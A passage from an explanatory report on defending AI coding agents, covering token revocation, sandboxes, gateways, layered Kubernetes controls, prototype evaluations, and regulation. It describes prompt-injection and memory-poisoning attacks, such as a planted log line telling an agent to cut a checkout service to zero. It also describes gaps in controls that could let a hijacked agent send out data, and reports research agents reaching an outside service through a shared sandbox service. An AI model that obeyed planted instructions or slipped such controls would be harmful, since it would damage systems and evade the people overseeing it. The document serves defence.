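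In the first row, each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, so the lifetimes add up. Agents that can keep exchanging tokens with one another could extend the total further.

The check in the last row is known in OAuth as *introspection*. It ends access fastest of these options, but it adds a request to every action, and the service has to refuse everyone if the authorization server goes down. Ten minutes of leftover access is probably acceptable for opening pull requests, but the extra check is worth the delay for payments or production systems.

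An authorization server can also announce changes, such as an ended session or a disabled account. Kasselman and colleagues say that a service that receives this signal must stop using the affected tokens without undue delay, but subscribing to the signals is optional. *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* includes another approach, the Token Status List, in which an issuer publishes the status of many tokens in one compact list that services can download.

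A broker makes withdrawal simpler because the agent has no token to keep using. Once the broker has been notified that Alice has withdrawn, it can refuse the agent's next request. The tool servers may still hold tokens from earlier exchanges, so the employer has to revoke those or wait for them to expire.

If Alice leaves the company, the employer also has to find every agent that works in her name. Disabling her account at the authorization server blocks new delegated tokens, but refresh tokens need separate attention because they can let a program continue when she isn't signed in. If she had given the agent a personal token from the code host, someone would have to delete it there. An agent with its own powerful account would keep its access after hers was disabled.

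Some of Alice's agents may do work the company still needs, such as a nightly check for outdated packages. Those agents should run under their own identities, with their own narrow permissions and another employee responsible for them. The company should also review the pull requests that agents opened for Alice shortly before she left, because revoking a token doesn't close them.

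## Running the controls together in a deployed system

A credential broker needs an authorization server, a set of rules and someone to maintain both, so Alice can't set one up alone. The controls available to her depend on where the agent and the model run and on who manages those machines.

### Four settings compared

The table compares four common settings. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so a company can run it on its own servers.

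| | Developer's laptop | Company using a hosted model | Company serving an open-weight model | Laboratory's research cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controls | Operating-system sandbox, network allowlist, approval prompts | Gateway, short-lived tokens, microVMs, package mirror, credential broker | The same, plus remote attestation and weight hashes | Virtual machines, offline sandboxes, cluster-wide network controls, monitoring |
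| Who runs them | Alice, within limits her employer sets | The employer, while the provider secures the model | The employer, including the GPUs and serving software | Infrastructure staff and a security team that can stop experiments |
| What they assume | Little beyond the laptop | An authorization server, a cloud platform and log storage | All of that, plus GPUs with a confidential mode | Separate networks and staff on call at all hours |
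| Main cost | Alice's time | Staff time | Staff time and lost GPU throughput | Slower research and interrupted runs |
| Main gap | Malicious code that gets Alice's own access | A provider that misuses prompts | A backdoor in the published weights | Unknown flaws in services that sandboxes share |

In all four settings, an agent can still follow a planted instruction that stays within its permissions.

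On a laptop, the agent usually runs under Alice's account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such an agent can impersonate its user and act with broad access. Keys also tend to end up in local files, and the employer struggles to keep a central list of its agents. The employer can require the sandbox on company laptops and send model calls through a gateway. But tool calls still run on Alice's machine, and a malicious package that escapes the sandbox can do whatever she can.

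If the employer moves the agent to a machine it manages, the platform can attest to the agent's identity and a broker can hold the secrets. The model provider can still read every prompt. Unless the provider offers remote attestation, the employer also has to rely on the provider's statement of which model answered.

These controls add little waiting time. Suppose Alice's task takes 200 model calls and 200 tool calls. Starting one microVM takes about 0.1 seconds. A gateway inside a TEE adds six milliseconds per model call, or 1.2 seconds in all. Checking all 200 tool calls takes well under a tenth of a second, so the total is less than two seconds, not counting network delays or package installation. The employer probably spends far more time writing rules, keeping them current and helping developers whose agents get stuck.

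A company that serves an open-weight model itself doesn't have to trust an outside model provider. If it rents the servers, attestation can protect the prompts from the cloud company, though confidential mode reduced serving throughput by 1.5% to 63% in published tests. If it owns the servers, attestation mainly guards against its own administrators. Either way, the company takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as patching the serving software and watching for misuse. It can use a hash to confirm that its weights match the published ones, but a match doesn't show that the model is safe.

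In a research cluster, the model itself may attack the systems around it. Laboratories sometimes run new models for days with reduced safeguards, on tasks that reward breaking into software. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a service that many sandboxes shared, so a laboratory has to check shared services as carefully as the sandboxes. It also needs staff who can stop an experiment at any hour, even when an alert might be false.

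### A seven-layer design for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes how a company could combine most of these controls on Kubernetes. The October 2026 design covers agents that manage a company's running software, and it assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent tries to do. It has seven layers:

1. Every agent has its own identity and carries the delegated authority of the person who made the request.
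2. Kubernetes checks each change against fixed rules, even if the request comes with a stolen token.
3. Generated code runs under gVisor or in a small virtual machine.
4. The network blocks all traffic except to listed destinations.
5. A gateway checks every tool call, including its arguments.
6. Tool servers hold the secrets, and the agent that reads untrusted text is separate from the agent that plans actions.
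7. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel can kill a process that opens a forbidden file.

Approval rules and budgets apply across all seven. A budget helps even when nobody is attacking. For example, an agent might keep restarting a service that fails because of a broken database. With a limit on restarts, the system would stop the agent and call an engineer.

Podala Narasimha follows an attack through the design. An attacker writes a log line instructing any agent that reads it to cut a shop's checkout service to zero running copies. The reading agent passes the planning agent a summary, marked as quoted data. If the planning agent requests zero copies anyway, the gateway rejects the request, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, Kubernetes rejects the change.

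The separation between the two agents still relies partly on a model treating quoted text as data, while the gateway and Kubernetes apply fixed rules. But the sample Kubernetes rule covers only accounts in the agents' own area of the cluster, and the design sends changes through tool servers whose accounts are in a different area. A company that copied the sample unchanged would lose the last barrier without noticing. The fix is simple, since Podala Narasimha's list of components does include rules for tool servers.

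The sample network rule also lets agents contact the model host directly, because sending model calls through the gateway is optional. So a hijacked agent could still send data to an attacker's account on that host, unless the company requires model calls to go through the gateway.

The amount of work depends partly on the cloud provider. The table shows what the three largest managed Kubernetes services offered in late 2026, according to Podala Narasimha.

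| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived cloud credentials | Included | Included | Included |
| Stronger sandbox for generated code | The customer installs it | Small virtual machines, on certain machine types | gVisor, with sandboxes started in advance |
| Outbound rules by site name | The customer adds other software | A paid add-on | Included with Google's newer network system |
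| Gateway for tool calls | The customer installs it | The customer installs it | The customer installs it |

On Amazon's service, the customer therefore also has to patch the sandbox software. Microsoft warns that its outbound rules may slow traffic above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one *pod*, a group of containers that run together. Google's outbound rules handle at most 50 IP addresses per site name.

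More layers also mean more rules in different places, and these can become inconsistent as people edit them. Podala Narasimha recommends testing that they agree. The design includes a table of which layers address which threats, but no measurements of delays, costs or how often the layers stop attacks.

### Adding one layer at a time

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) measures what each layer contributes. Its November 2026 prototype decides whether to allow requests that an agent might make. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks of eight kinds, and ran them through different combinations of checks. They then repeated the test on nine more sets of requests. The experiment did not involve a language model.

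The simplest version checked only whether the caller's role allowed the tool and the type of data. The next version also checked that the caller and the data belonged to the same *tenant*, a customer or department whose data the system keeps separate. The table shows averages over the ten sets.

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 70.5% | 0% |
| Role and tenant | 74.3% | 0% |
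| Role, tenant, policy and risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| The same, plus signed credentials, attestation or both | 77.5% | 4.3% |

Most of the improvement over roles came from the tenant check, which an ordinary access list can perform without refusing legitimate requests. The extra policy rules and risk score raised the share of attacks blocked by another 2.3 percentage points but also refused about one legitimate request in 23. If that rate applied to Alice's 200 tool calls, almost nine would be mistakenly refused.

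Credentials and attestation added only 0.8 points, but this understates their value because few of the test attacks used a bad credential, and the policy already blocked most of those for other reasons. Eight attacks in the first set looked legitimate in every other respect, and the signature checks caught all of them.

In that test, every request with a bad credential also came from altered software, so either check alone was enough. The researchers then assigned the two faults separately. Across the ten sets, 92 attacks with at least one of these faults got past the policy. The credential check caught 61, attestation caught 58, and together they caught all 92. Each check therefore caught attacks that the other missed, though neither would detect a thief using a stolen signing key.

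Planted instructions were much harder to stop. In the first set, 46.6% of prompt injections succeeded even with every layer on, as did 57.9% of attacks that planted false information in an agent's memory. The risk score shows why. It combines three risk ratings from 0 to 100 with a trust rating t from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × prompt + 0.25 × user + 0.20 × data + 20 × (1 − t)

The system refuses requests that score above 75. Suppose a request has a prompt rating of 90, user and data ratings of 50, and a trust rating of 0.8. Its score is 31.5 + 12.5 + 10 + 4 = 58, so it passes despite the highly suspicious prompt. Even a prompt rating of 100 adds only 35 points.

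Lowering the limit to 60 would have blocked 92 more attacks in the first set but raised mistaken refusals from 4.7% to 18.6%. At that rate, about 37 of Alice's 200 calls would fail.

Ali and colleagues also tested two simpler rules on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES. The first let an agent send things only to destinations that the user had named or the organisation already knew. The second required a matching word in the user's request for risky actions such as deletion. The rules blocked the attacker's calls in 523 of 588 cases (88.9%) and allowed every needed call in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. They missed attacks that sent harmful content to an allowed destination, such as a phishing link sent to a real colleague. The test replayed calls from the benchmark's solutions, so it doesn't show how a live agent would react to a refusal.

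The prototype simulated its isolation layer by hashing each request inside the same program, without creating any barrier. Its attestation used a shared secret instead of a hardware signature. The results therefore don't show how much a sandbox or a TEE adds. The researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so the totals reflect their choice of attacks. The full set of checks took about 0.1 milliseconds per request, excluding network delays.

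### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tests a different combination of controls with live models. It simulates eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. When an agent contacts another organisation, ATI checks its identity, whether a trusted organisation vouches for it, and whether the receiving agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions. ATI then checks each database read or write and records those it allows in a hash-chained log.

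The evaluation covered 14 attack scenarios, each tried with five wordings on five models, three times per combination, for a total of 75 trials per scenario. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. Four of the judges were also models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of votes.

The reported share of attacks that were stopped rose from 43% without ATI to 84% with all the blocking layers. But for three of the scenarios, the researchers ran only two of the five stages and inferred the results for the rest. The table leaves out those three scenarios and averages the other 11.

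| Layer added | Attacks stopped | Largest improvement from this layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| Identity | 48% | Outsider without an account, from 20% to 100% |
| Trust | 57% | Compromised partner organisation, from 37% to 93% |
| Attestation | 69% | Swapped model, from 0% to 100% |
| Policy | 80% | Repeated transaction, from 15% to 75% |

Each layer helped against attacks that the earlier layers had mostly let through. Attestation made the clearest difference because the substitute model worked normally, so the agents had no sign that anything was wrong. The result for compromised partners is less impressive than it looks, since ATI blocks a partner only after someone has marked it as compromised.

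No layer helped with prompt injection, which failed in 51% of ATI's trials at the start and 52% at the end. The attacks failed because of the models' own resistance, which was 0% for two models and 93% for another. A company that tested only the strongest model could easily think its controls were working. Results for scenarios that no layer targeted moved by 10 to 25 percentage points between stages, so small differences in the table mean little.

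ATI didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of legitimate tasks without it and 92% with it, and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request.

ATI's results also come from a prototype. All eight organisations ran inside one program, and attestation compared values within that program, so an attacker who controlled the machine could have faked those values. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by late 2026. Nguyen and Husain have released ATI as an installable package, but their tests used the single-program simulation rather than the package.

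In both prototypes, an extra layer helped mostly by stopping a different kind of attack. That is a good reason to combine layers, but it gives little evidence about how well several layers hold against one determined attacker. Neither study included an attacker who kept changing tactics until something worked.

### What official and industry bodies ask for

NIST has shown interest in agent identity but hasn't yet published requirements. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to agents. One possible use case is software development, which would cover Alice's agent. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples. Its first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, although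 ATI's tests suggest that checks between organisations matter.

The proposal also includes a question for the public about how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and two blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the responsible NIST centre, the NCCoE, still describes a "potential" project and invites comments.

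The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its control overlays for AI systems in October for the same reason. An *overlay* adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The latest document it offers is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, so companies can't yet use an overlay for agents. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

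NIST's guidance on tokens is further along, as it finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines aren't specific to AI, but a coding agent's tokens need the same protection.

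The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, which is also voluntary, divides responsibility among the parties involved. Model developers should train models to resist prompt injection, and businesses that deploy agents should provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide how much access to give agents. This division matches the table of settings fairly well, except that on a laptop Alice is both a user and the person who sets up the sandbox.

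The brief also discusses a simple test for risky combinations of capabilities. An agent is most dangerous when it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Alice's agent can do all three, because it reads her employer's code and strangers' package notes and can open a pull request. Leaving the pull request to Alice or a separate program would remove the third capability. The Forum acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful.

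The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to certain uses. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, Article 12 requires automatic event logging. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

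Alice's coding agent is probably not high-risk, but a system that her employer used to evaluate developers' performance could be. Article 12 doesn't specifically require logs to contain full prompts. An employer may therefore be able to keep basic event records for six months and delete the prompts sooner.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

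The Act places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required them to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce that duty from 2 August 2026. It is the most relevant duty for a laboratory's research cluster, but it doesn't specify controls such as offline sandboxes.

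### How many organisations use these controls

Good adoption figures are scarce. In Prasakis's small survey, 38% of coding-agent users were running an agent in a sandbox. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 50%. The survey counted individuals rather than organisations, and Prasakis develops his own sandbox.

GitGuardian found that most credentials leaked in 2022 still worked four years later, which is an indirect measure of how well organisations manage their credentials. But the company sells leak-detection tools, so it benefits when the problem looks serious, and organisations that leak keys may be more careless than others.

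NIST's August post, based on public comments and conversations with the industry, describes giving agents a person's own credentials as a common pattern. It also notes that developers often use long-lived API keys because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST doesn't sell security products, so it has no sales motive to overstate these problems, but the post gives no percentages for either practice.

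A questionnaire may not be the best way to measure adoption, because a company can truthfully report that it has a gateway while half its developers bypass it with personal keys. A company could detect this by checking what share of billed model calls appear in the gateway's log, or by counting keys with no expiry date. Alice's employer could do both with its existing records.
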